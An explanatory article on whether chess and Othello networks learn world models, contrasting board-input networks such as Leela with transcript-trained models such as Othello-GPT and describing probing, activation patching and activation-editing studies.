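# Chess networks that see the board and language models that read the moves, as evidence of world models

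## Two ways of showing a chess game to a network

In research on neural networks, a world model is an internal representation of a system's state that the network uses to produce its output. In a fuller sense, the term also covers how actions change that state. Board games are a convenient place to look for world models. The world is a board with pieces on it, and an ordinary program can compute the exact position after every move, so researchers can compare the network's internals with the correct position.

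Much of the interest comes from a dispute about whether language models, which learn to predict the next word, pick up only statistical regularities in text or also something about the process that produced the text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied this question using the board game Othello. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did the same with chess. Such networks are transcript models, which receive the moves played so far and learn to predict the next move or character.

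A board-input network receives the position itself. The main example is the network inside Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), an open-source chess engine that follows the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for representations of future moves inside this network.

### One position, three questions

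A chess game might begin 1.e4 d5 2.exd5 Qxd5. Chess notation labels the columns a to h and the rows 1 to 8, counting from White's side. White moves a pawn to e4, Black moves a pawn to d5, White's pawn captures Black's, and Black's queen captures White's pawn. This sequence has four plies, where a ply is one move by one player (several of the chess papers call it a "move"). It is now White's turn, each side has lost a pawn, and Black's queen is in the middle of the board.

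Questions about a chess position can concern its current state, the consequences of the rules, or the future. The black queen's location on d5 is part of the current state. The rules determine that a white knight on c3 would attack the queen, because a knight jumps two squares one way and one square the other. Black's reply to 3.Nc3 is in the future, and it is usually 3...Qa5, sometimes 3...Qd6 or 3...Qd8.

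A board-input network is given the queen's square, while a transcript model has to infer the square and the two captures from the moves. Neither input contains Black's reply to 3.Nc3, because Black has not played it yet.

### The position as input

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied takes in 12 bitmaps, one for each type of piece of either colour. A bitmap is an 8×8 grid with a 1 wherever that kind of piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. In the example, the bitmap for the opponent's queen has a single 1, on d5. The bitmap for the opponent's pawns has seven 1s, with none in the d-column, and the bitmap for White's pawns has a gap on e2. A few more grids, each with the same value on all 64 squares, encode castling rights and similar facts that the positions of the pieces don't determine.

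Leela's encoding labels the pieces "player" and "opponent" rather than white and black, and turns the board so that the player to move is always on the same side. Leela therefore doesn't have to learn the symmetry between White and Black.

The network then treats each of the 64 squares as one token, which in a language model would be a word or part of a word. The token for d5 contains the entry "opponent's queen" and a positional code of 64 binary numbers that marks which other squares some type of piece could reach from d5 in one move. The code for c3 marks d5 because a knight can make that jump, but it does not record which piece makes it. The input therefore supplies part of the geometry of the rules, so the network does not have to learn everything it needs to answer the question about the knight.

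A position can also be given to a network as text. Chess programs exchange positions in a one-line code called FEN, in which the fifth row of the example is written "3q4", meaning three empty squares, a black queen and four empty squares. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the architecture that Leela now uses, contrasts that architecture's input with that of an earlier transformer by Ruoss and colleagues, which took 77 tokens drawn from such a code. The earlier transformer is still a board-input network, because its text gives the locations of the pieces.

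### The moves as input

Karvonen's chess models receive the game as players write it down, one character per token, from a vocabulary of 32 characters. The example is 19 characters long, including spaces. The models start from random weights, without being given the rules or the starting position, and are trained only to predict the next character. They can learn that Black's queen starts on d8 only from the millions of games in their training data.

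How much a network that reads moves must infer about the board depends on the notation. "Qxd5" shows that a queen captured something on d5, but not whose queen it was, where it came from or what it took. Standard notation therefore provides much of the information about the last move, but the network has to infer more about pieces that moved long ago or have never moved.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, used a simpler notation called UCI, which records only the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on. The same game becomes e2e4 d7d5 e4d5 d8d5. The notation doesn't name the pieces or mark captures. The token "d5" occurs three times, and the piece that lands there is first a black pawn, then a white pawn, then a black queen. Working out the position from this string requires knowing where all the pieces start, that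 players alternate, and that a piece landing on an occupied square removes the piece already there.

Othello-GPT also receives only a list of moves. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues gave the model a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. A disc can change colour several times in a game, but the transcript doesn't record these flips.

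A transcript can still work as an input for chess. Monroe and colleagues report that Allie, a transcript model, predicts human players' moves with 55.7% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for their own board-input network, Maia-3, both without search. Maia-3 has fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters, but that may have more to do with the design of the two networks than with what their inputs contain.

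### A divide of degree

The original Leela receives recent positions as well as the current one. *UniMaia* (2026), a paper that builds on Leela's networks, lists 112 input grids. Each of the eight most recent positions, including the current one, takes 13 grids (twelve for the pieces and one that flags a repetition), which makes 104. Of the other eight grids, four hold castling rights, one gives the side to move, one counts moves without a capture or pawn move, one is unused and filled with zeros, and one is filled with ones to help mark the edge of the board.

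In the example only five positions have occurred, counting the starting one, so all of them fit in Leela's input. Comparing them reveals the four moves, so at this stage of the game the input contains everything in the transcript. Both kinds of network receive information about past play, but only the kind that sees the board is given the present position directly.

A network needs little history to play chess well. Once the input includes castling rights, repetitions and similar information, the current position determines which moves are legal and how good they are. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that including earlier positions gives a "marginal empirical increase in performance". History helps more in predicting human moves, since people follow plans. Monroe and colleagues found a substantial gain from adding seven past positions and no significant gain from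 adding more. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned their copy of Leela to work without any history, which makes the contrast with a transcript model as clear as possible in their experiments.

### Inside the network

Leela's current networks, Othello-GPT, and Karvonen's models are all transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. The vector that each token carries through the layers, and that every layer updates, is called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, whereas the weights are fixed during training.

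An attention head is one of several units in a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, the head computes weights over the tokens that token can draw on, then brings in a weighted mixture of their information. The token that receives the information is called the query, and each token it draws from is called a key. In Leela, each head has 64×64, or 4,096, weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. The network has 15 layers of 24 heads.

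In Leela, attention runs in all directions, so the vectors for c3 and d5 can each use information from the other. In a transcript model, a token can use information only from earlier tokens. The vector at Black's first "d5" therefore can't contain anything about the queen that will capture there later, and only the vectors at the end of the string can contain information about the whole game. A researcher studying Leela can look at 64 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each square. In Karvonen's models, the natural place to look for all 64 squares at once is the single vector of 512 numbers at the latest character.

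### From activations to a move

Leela has two output units, called heads (unrelated to attention heads). The policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and the value head gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. For the move 3.Nc3, the policy head computes a score from the final vectors of just two squares, b1, where the knight stands, and c3, where it would land. It then discards all illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. Leela's legal play is therefore no evidence that the network knows the rules. Transcript models have no such filter. Karvonen's can output any of its 32 characters at any point, so a legal move from it is some evidence that it knows the rules.

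As an engine, Leela combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a procedure that runs outside it. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes the loop. The program keeps a tree of positions with the current one at the root. Each visit starts at the root and at every step follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through that move, P is the probability from the policy head, N is the number of visits the move has already had, N_total is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as a move collects visits, so promising moves come first and neglected ones get a turn later. When a visit arrives at a new position, the network evaluates it and the program passes the result back up the tree. After a set number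 of visits the engine plays the move that has received the most.

MCTS considers Black's reply to 3.Nc3 by playing the move on its own board, giving the new position to the network, and reading the probability the network assigns to 3...Qa5. Jenner and colleagues turned this search off and used only the policy head, running the network once per position. Any representation of Black's reply would therefore have to arise within that single pass.

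The way each network is trained gives some reason to expect a world model. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that Leela's policy head is trained to match the share of visits each move received in a search. In effect, the network learns to guess in one pass what a search would conclude, and some internal look-ahead would plausibly help with that. A transcript model learns to predict what comes next in the game record, and knowing where the pieces are helps it do so.

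### Instruments

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. In the example, one could take the vector at the last character of the transcript and train a probe to predict whether d5 is empty or which of the 12 piece types (six white and six black) is on it. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the vector and converts them into probabilities, so it has little capacity to work out the position by itself.

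Two baselines help to judge a probe's accuracy. The input baseline is the same probe's accuracy on the network's raw input, and the random-initialisation baseline is its accuracy on an untrained copy of the network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers use activation patching to test whether the output depends on it. They run the network on a clean position and on a corrupted one that differs in a detail, such as having the black queen back on d8. They then repeat the clean run with one activation swapped in from the corrupted run, such as the vector for d5 after layer 10. If the probability of 3.Nc3 drops, the output depended on something in that vector that the corruption had changed. Ablation is a blunter method that sets a component or a connection to zero. Zeroing one attention weight with c3 as the query and d5 as the key stops that head from carrying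 information from d5 to c3 and leaves the rest of the network alone.

Jenner and colleagues measure such effects in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1 lowers a 50% probability to about 27%, and a 90% probability to about 77%.

Activation patching suits Leela because each of its 64 tokens stands for the same square in both runs. In a transcript, the queen can't be put back on d8 without changing the moves. Li et al. and Karvonen instead leave the transcript unchanged, edit the activations so that a probe decodes a different board from them, and check whether the predicted moves fit that board.

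### State tracking, look-ahead and search

State tracking means working out the current position from the moves that led to it. For example, the moves e2e4 d7d5 e4d5 d8d5 put Black's queen on d5. The rules of chess determine each step.

Look-ahead means representing moves that nobody has played yet and using them to choose the current one. A network is looking ahead if it prefers 3.Nc3 because it represents the queen having to move again. Correctly guessing 3...Qa5 would not be enough. That reply is so common in this opening that a network could produce it from memory, without working anything out from the position or using the guess to choose White's move.

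Search is look-ahead that compares several lines of play, such as those that follow 3.Nc3 and those that follow 3.d4. Jenner and colleagues list as a limitation that they followed only one line, the principal variation, which is the best line of play for both sides. They used tactical puzzles, which have a single such line, whereas an opening position with three reasonable replies hardly does. They count in plies, or single turns by one player, so their "3rd move" is the player's own next turn. In 3.Nc3 Qa5 4.d4, it would be 4.d4.

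"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" discusses the studies of Othello and chess transcripts as related work, and calls board tracking in such models "orthogonal" to its own research. Leela already receives the current state as input, and the paper reports that the network looks ahead to future moves.

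## What a probe can show when the board is given and when it is not

It is almost inevitable that a probe can recover every piece from a middle layer of Leela, because the network receives the board as input. The same result is a discovery in a transcript model, which receives only the moves.

Let m be the list of moves played so far, b the resulting position, and y the best continuation from that position. Then b = F(m), where F is playing the moves through on a board. If castling rights and similar facts count as part of the position, y = G(b), where G is perfect analysis with a fixed rule for breaking ties. A transcript model receives m, and a board-input network receives b.

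### Presence and accessibility

Each layer of a network computes its activations from the layer below, and the lowest layer computes them from the input. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits what such a chain can do. If x is the input, z the activations at some layer and q any quantity of interest, then

I(q; z) ≤ I(q; x)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about q but can't add any. No layer of Leela contains more information about the board than its input does, and no layer of a transcript model contains more than the moves do.

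Since b = F(m), the moves determine the board, so a transcript contains all the information about the position before the first layer processes it. Since y = G(b), a position contains all the information about its best continuation in the same sense. Mutual information does not measure how much computation it takes to work out the position or the continuation.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved the equivalent for BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a series of vectors. If BERT never produces the same vector for different contexts, which is a mild assumption, its vectors contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They therefore doubted whether probing makes sense as a scientific undertaking, and wanted a more formal definition of how easy a quantity is to extract.

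*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) had proposed one a few months earlier, with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. The proposal is to restrict the observer to a fixed family V of functions, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about q is then the average error of the best function f in that family:

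H_V(q | z) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(q | z)

The usable information in z is how much z reduces the uncertainty of the best guess available to a probe from the family of functions V. If V contains every function, this measure equals mutual information. With a narrower family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, because computation can make information usable by a simple probe when it wasn't before. A probe therefore measures how accessible the board or the best continuation has become, not whether it is present, since both are already present in either kind of input, the board or the list of moves.

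Researchers disagree about how powerful the probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate one available, because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. In chess, however, a probe large enough to learn F could work out the board from the transcript by itself, so its accuracy on a transcript model's activations would be no evidence about the model. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues accept the inequality but conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. They treat the family of probes as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a quantity. On that view, a linear probe tests whether some weighted sum of the activations gives the quantity.

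### The gain over the input

To credit a network with making a quantity accessible, one has to subtract what the same probe could get from the input. For layer l,

gain(l) = accuracy of the probe on z_l − accuracy of the same probe on x

where the second term is the input baseline. Take the black queen on d5 from the example game. Leela's input contains its location as a 1 in one bitmap, which a linear probe only has to copy. The input baseline is 100%, so the gain can't be above zero at any layer.

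In the transcript, the UCI move d8d5 moves whatever piece is on d8 to d5. That piece is a queen in the example, but it would be a rook if Black had earlier moved the queen away and castled queenside. A linear probe on the raw moves adds up a separate contribution from each move, and no such sum can account for every combination of earlier and later moves. The probe will make mistakes that a probe on the language model's activations could avoid.

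The fair baseline for testing whether a network has worked out the board is the whole input. Studies of language models often use a single word without its context instead. The equivalent in Karvonen's models would be the latest character, which is a "5" in the example and contains almost nothing about the board. Against that baseline, merely gathering the earlier moves in one place would count as a gain. The equivalent in Leela is the token for a single square. The token for c3 starts with no information about what stands on d5 and may contain plenty after one layer of attention, even though Leela's input already included the queen's square.

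The random-initialisation baseline shows how much of a probe's success comes from the architecture before any learning, rather than from the form of the input, which the input baseline measures. An untrained network also transforms its input, and its random weights can spread the input over many more numbers, which may be enough to make a quantity easier for a linear probe to find.

Finding the current board inside Leela would probably be weak evidence by both comparisons, because the residual stream of an untrained copy also carries the input forward. Finding a future move is much stronger evidence. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the square where the player's next move will land, and it was right 92% of the time on Leela and 15% on a randomly initialised copy given the same positions.

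Hewitt and colleagues found a flaw in the simple subtraction. Suppose a linear probe can tell from the raw board where the next capture will happen in 60 of 100 positions, and a late layer of the network retains only the answers for the 40 harder ones. The probe scores 60% on the input and 40% on the layer, for a gain of −20 points, although the layer contains exactly what the network worked out. Conditional probing avoids this by letting the probe use the input and the activations together:

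conditional gain(l) = accuracy on [x, z_l] − accuracy on [x, 0]

The 0 stands for a vector of zeros used in place of the activations. In the example, the result is ideally 100 − 60, or 40 points.

One test of the method used parts of speech, which are often obvious from the word alone. In ELMo, a language model with two contextual layers, the simple gain fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second, while the conditional gain fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers, a simple probe combines two trends in one curve. The part-of-speech information that the input already supplied decayed with depth, while the information the network had added lasted into deeper layers.

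### What each input leaves to compute

How much a gain would mean depends on how much computation it takes to get the quantity from the input. A quantity is given if a linear probe can copy it from the input, and easily derived if a short, fixed calculation on a few parts of the input is enough. Other quantities take more computation, such as a long chain of steps, a comparison of many possibilities or an estimate from a whole game.

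Even when a network is given the board, a linear probe of that input can't read off every fact that is easy to derive from it. For example, if a black king is on a8 or e8 and a white rook is on a1 or e1, with nothing between them, Black is in check only when the two pieces are on the same file. A linear probe adds one number for the king's square to one for the rook's, so its scores for the two checks (a8 with a1, and e8 with e1) have the same total as its scores for the two positions without check (a8 with e1, and e8 with a1). It therefore can't put both checks above a threshold and both of the other positions below it. A network could easily solve the problem by multiplying pairs of inputs.

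| Quantity | Board-input network | Transcript model |
|---|---|---|
| Piece positions | Given | Real computation: follow every piece through the game |
| Attacks and pins | Easily derived | Real computation to find the board, then easily derived |
| Future moves | Real computation | Real computation, for the board and then for the moves |
| Player skill | Real computation, from weak evidence | Real computation, from the moves of the whole game |

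The work in the first row of the transcript column is long but simple. Each move changes a few squares by a fixed rule, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of moves. Nobody knows a comparably short procedure for G. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* uses a round figure of about 25 legal moves per ply, which gives about 15,600 lines three plies deep and almost 250 million lines six plies deep. A strong player ignores most of them, and a network presumably does too, but this requires picking out the ones that matter. The bitmaps don't store the position of a piece two plies from now, so a probe that finds it after several layers has found something the network computed. The network could still be relying on a memorised association between a pattern and the move that usually follows, and probe accuracy alone can't rule this out.

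Player skill is the only quantity in the table about which the transcript carries more information than the board. Since the board b is a function of the moves m, the data-processing inequality gives I(skill; b) ≤ I(skill; m). The openings 1.d4 d5 2.c4 and 1.c4 d5 2.d4 lead to the same position, and the position alone doesn't show which order White chose. Nor does it show most blunders that the opponent failed to punish. Even the full transcript only allows an estimate of skill, because weak players sometimes play good games.

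One reason to still look for the board inside a board-input network is to learn whether its late layers keep it. Leela's policy head reads only two squares per move, and a filter removes illegal moves, so the last layer has to contain how good each legal move is, but perhaps not what stands in a distant corner. If probe accuracy for piece positions falls with depth, the simple gain turns negative, and the curve shows which facts the network discards and at which layers. This result would be evidence about how the network uses the board, not about whether it has one.

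### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

The study of AlphaZero by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues is a large worked example of probing with the board given. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, each of which adds its result to the activations that enter it:

z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)

Here z_0 is the input and f_d is what the block at depth d computes. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function of z_0 that a program can calculate. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 of their own. These range from whether the player has both bishops to whether the opponent threatens mate in one.

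They drew 100,000 games from ChessBase, an archive of human play, and removed duplicate positions. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. The probes were linear (logistic for yes-or-no concepts), with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. For numerical concepts, the score was r², the share of the variation that the probe explains. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the examples and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero.

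A separate probe was trained for every concept, at every depth, and at many points in the network's one million training steps. A plot of the scores by depth and training step includes two baselines, the raw input at depth 0 and the network with random weights at step 0. Control probes trained on random labels scored zero throughout. For a linear observer, r² is proportional to usable information, so a rise in r² with depth means the network has made the concept more accessible.

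For many concepts, both baselines were low. Until about 32,000 training steps, scores often stayed low at every depth. After that, they rose quickly over the first blocks and typically levelled off after the tenth. This is a gain over the input that probing for piece positions could never show. But most of these concepts belong in the "easily derived" row of the table. Stockfish's evaluation function calculates its terms from the current position, and the rest of the engine does the looking ahead. A gain on "threats" or "king safety" therefore shows that AlphaZero's network has learned useful descriptions of the current board.

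Two results suggest that the network represents a little of what could happen next. The score for whether the opponent threatens mate kept rising through the whole network, and a mate threat is by definition a fact about the next move. The second result comes from a probe trained on the activations at depth 10 to predict Stockfish's total score. Among the probe's most extreme errors, McGrath and colleagues found 12 positions where its estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's. In all 12, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's static score still counted the queen, whereas the network's activations seemed to allow for its loss. Twelve positions chosen for their extreme errors are weak evidence, but they suggest that the network represents some consequences of captures before they happen.

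The plots also show information fading. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score, which measures the pieces each side has, became harder to predict from the later layers. A probe could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" term from early layers but not from the last one. In a separate analysis, the researchers tried to reproduce the value head's output from six Stockfish concepts, using

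v ≈ tanh(w · c + w_0)

where c is the list of concept scores and w the weight on each. Material and space gained significant weight first, after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, with large increases only from about 32,000. Imbalance ended with almost none, so the network appears to drop a quantity that its evaluation doesn't need. When they used only differences in the number of pieces, the weights approached the conventional values of the pieces by about 128,000 steps.

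All of these results are correlations, as the paper acknowledges. A probe for threats may succeed by detecting something else that usually accompanies threats in human games, such as the number of pieces in contact. The regression on the value head provides slightly stronger evidence, but a concept can predict the output without causing it. Only an intervention such as activation patching could establish whether it does.

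The method can also find only concepts that someone has already written down. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without human labels. From a given position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a preferred line of play and inferior alternatives. The researchers looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

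v · z_t(preferred) ≥ v · z_t(inferior)

at every step t, where z_t is the network's activation for the position reached at that step. They kept only vectors whose example positions helped to train a weaker version of AlphaZero, a test that removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed another 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't account for those vectors consistently better than human games did.

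Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles. Their individual scores went from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3, and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and note that the players may just have become more willing to look for counterintuitive moves. The study had no control group.

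The study suggests that AlphaZero's activations contain chess knowledge beyond the standard human vocabulary. It is weaker evidence of look-ahead inside the network, although the concepts concern long plans. The search supplied the sequences, and the network processed each position in them as the current board. A direction in those activations could therefore separate good plans from bad ones even if the network had not represented the plan at the first position. Jenner and colleagues also note that neither of these AlphaZero projects specifically analysed whether the network performs search or look-ahead.

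### Input and training target

The board-input networks and transcript models at the centre of this comparison differ both in their inputs and in what they learned to predict. What a network learns to predict affects whether looking ahead helps it.

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on games in which a program chose each move at random from the legal ones. If a position has k legal moves, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 1/k. To make that prediction, the model has to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, which depends on the positions and colours of the discs. Random games are therefore well suited to encouraging state tracking, and probes do recover the discs far better from the trained model than from an untrained one. But looking ahead to later moves would not improve the prediction, so a failure to find look-ahead in this model would not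 show that transcripts prevent it.

Training on human games, such as those Karvonen used, somewhat favors a model that calculates ahead. People choose many of their moves by calculating what will follow, so a model that could reproduce some of that calculation would predict those moves better. The benefit is limited because people also follow habits and overlook things, and the model has to predict their mistakes too.

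Leela's policy target, the share of visits each move received in a search, gives a much stronger reason. The loss that Sandmann and colleagues describe is a cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ π(a) log p(a), with π(a) = N(a) / Σ N

Here N(a) is the number of visits to move a, and p(a) is the policy head's probability for it. If a search spent 600 of its 800 visits on 3.Nc3, the target for that move would be 0.75. The search distributes its visits partly based on its evaluations of positions several plies later, so the target contains the results of look-ahead. Leela's value head learns to predict the final result of the game, which also depends on later moves.

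The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches run by an earlier model instead of its own. They consider the two objectives similar, and the policy target still reflects look-ahead in the same way. Such a target doesn't guarantee that the network will reach the right move. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles that intermediate layers solve but the final output gets wrong, even though the training target would put almost all of its weight on the solution.

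AlphaZero's 12 unusual positions fit the same explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that its search may stop halfway through an exchange, for instance after one side has captured a piece but before the other has recaptured. The piece count is then misleading, and the network can evaluate the position accurately only if it allows for the recapture. Stockfish extends its search until such exchanges are over, so its evaluation function doesn't need to allow for recaptures. If this hypothesis is right, AlphaZero's network looks a little way ahead because of its role in the engine.

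Leela's look-ahead may therefore depend more on its training target than on its input. Look-ahead would be no more useful to a network that learned to predict random legal moves from the board than it is to Othello-GPT. It would be as useful as it is to Leela if a network learned to match a search's visit counts from transcripts alone, though that network would first have to work out the position. The input could still matter, because a network that is given the board has more of its layers free to analyse future moves.

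Some existing networks pair input and target differently. Maia-3, for instance, receives the board and predicts human moves, so comparing its internals with Leela's would vary the target while keeping the kind of input similar. Fully separating the effects of input and target would require training networks of the same design on every combination of the two.

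## Recovering and editing the board inside transcript-trained models

To test whether transcript models track the board, researchers first examined the moves that chess models predict. They later probed and edited the networks' activations.

### Testing the board through prompts

Toshniwal and colleagues noticed that UCI notation makes it easy to test whether a language model tracks the board. Each move begins with the square a piece leaves, so a researcher can end the prompt there and see which destination the model predicts. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White's bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the prompt then ends in "f1" and the model predicts g1, it has probably got the type of piece wrong, because bishops only move diagonally. If it predicts g2, it has probably failed to track White's pawn there.

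"Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking" trained a 12-layer language model, with the same design as the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games. It then tested the model on 1,000 unfinished games, each 51 to 100 plies long and absent from the training data. With the largest training set, the model predicted a legal destination 97.7% of the time when given the piece that the player actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time when given another piece that could legally move. With 15,000 training games, the figures were 74.0% and 65.5%. The model did worse on pieces that the player didn't move, presumably because it had learned which moves people like to play as well as which ones are legal.

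To test piece locations more directly, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a variant on games in which a letter for the piece type preceded 15% of the moves. When a prompt ends in "N", this model should give the square of a knight. After training on 200,000 games, it gave the square of a movable piece of the right type 100.0% of the time when the prompt named the type that moved next, and 99.6% of the time for other types. These figures are higher than those for destinations, but the letters gave the model some information about the board during training, so the results are weaker evidence of what a model can learn from moves alone.

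The model also predicted less accurately without the earlier part of the game. Limiting attention to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 plies, lowered the legal-destination rate from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000 training games, and from 97.7% to 95.8% with 200,000. A model that tracks pieces should get worse under this limit, because a rook that last moved 40 plies ago is still on the board but its last move is outside the window. But a model could in principle predict legal moves from many learned patterns without representing the 64 squares internally, and testing with prompts can't rule this out.

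### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues looked inside Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello games. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise. The network has eight layers and represents each move with a vector of 512 numbers. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 games between people. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

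To test for memorisation, they trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been recalling whole games.

They then trained 64 probes per layer, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty from the vector at the latest move. These were small networks with one hidden layer:

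p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

where x is the activation vector, W₁ and W₂ are the probe's weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. At layer 7, the probes misclassified 26.2% of squares on an untrained network and 1.7% on the one trained on random games. In the trained network, the error had already fallen to 11.3% at layer 1, and it rose again to 4.6% at layer 8. On the version trained on human games, it never fell below 9.4%.

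The probe's 26.2% error on the untrained network is close to what it would get by knowing which squares are occupied and guessing the colours at random. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time, so about 47% of the squares have a disc on them on average. Guessing the colours of those discs would be wrong half the time, giving an error of about 23.5%. The occupied squares are easy to read from the transcript, because a disc never leaves the board once a player has placed it. Most of the improvement to 1.7% must therefore come from the colours, which depend on flips that the transcript doesn't record.

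The lowest error linear probes reached on the trained network was 20.4%, little better than the 26.7% without training, so they recovered the occupied squares but few of the colours. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear form. A probe with a hidden layer could compute some of the board state itself, but the same kind of probe never got below 25% error on the untrained network, so the low error on the trained network reflects something that network learned.

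### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that the probes decode, Li and colleagues edited its activations to represent a different board and checked the predicted moves against that board.

Suppose the probe decodes board B, and the target B′ differs from it in one disc, which is black instead of white. The edit moves the activations in the direction that makes the probe more likely to output B′:

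x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where L is the probe's error on B′ and α is the size of the step. Several such steps change the decoded disc. They edited only the vector at the latest move, since the prediction comes from there.

Editing a single layer was unlikely to work, because the next layer also draws on the vectors of earlier moves, which still contain information about the old board. In one example, the layer after the edit restored the disc's original colour. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in every layer from a chosen layer to the last, and got the best results when they started at layer 4. Starting too early meant editing layers that did not yet represent the board reliably, while a late start left the network too few layers to act on the change.

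They tested 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to boards no legal game can reach. If the new board had N legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the model's N most probable moves, plus the legal moves missing from them. Without an edit, the average was 2.68 errors for reachable boards and 2.59 for unreachable ones. With an edit, it fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, so the edited model made about six wrong predictions per 100 reachable boards and about three per 100 unreachable ones.

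The unreachable boards are the harder test. No transcript leads to them, so the model can't have learned their legal moves from examples of those positions and must have applied something more general to the edited activations. But it may not have needed a rule for the whole board. A move in Othello is legal if it traps discs along at least one line, and every line on an unreachable board can be one that appeared in training.

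Li and colleagues also used the edits to map which squares affect a prediction. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the version trained on human games, which makes sense because that model has to predict good moves.

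### Mine and yours

The failure of the linear probes depended on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the same Othello-GPT represents a disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

The first two moves of a game show how this differs from colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White plays C6, which traps the same disc on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again.

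| | Start, Black to move | After C5, White to move | After C6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, colour | Black | Black | Black |
| E5, owner | Mine | Yours | Mine |
| D5, colour | White | Black | White |
| D5, owner | Yours | Yours | Yours |

The disc on E5 stays the same colour, but its owner label changes every turn. The disc on D5 changes colour twice but is labelled "yours" throughout.

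Let s be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc is then

c = s · t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add up separate contributions from s and t, so it can't tell black from white, just as it couldn't detect check from the squares of the rook and king. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so it can succeed where a linear probe fails.

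This code is useful because it makes the rule for legal moves the same for both players. A legal move places a disc at one end of a line of "yours" with a "mine" at the other end. If the code used black and white instead, the network would need two versions of the rule and a way to select the right one.

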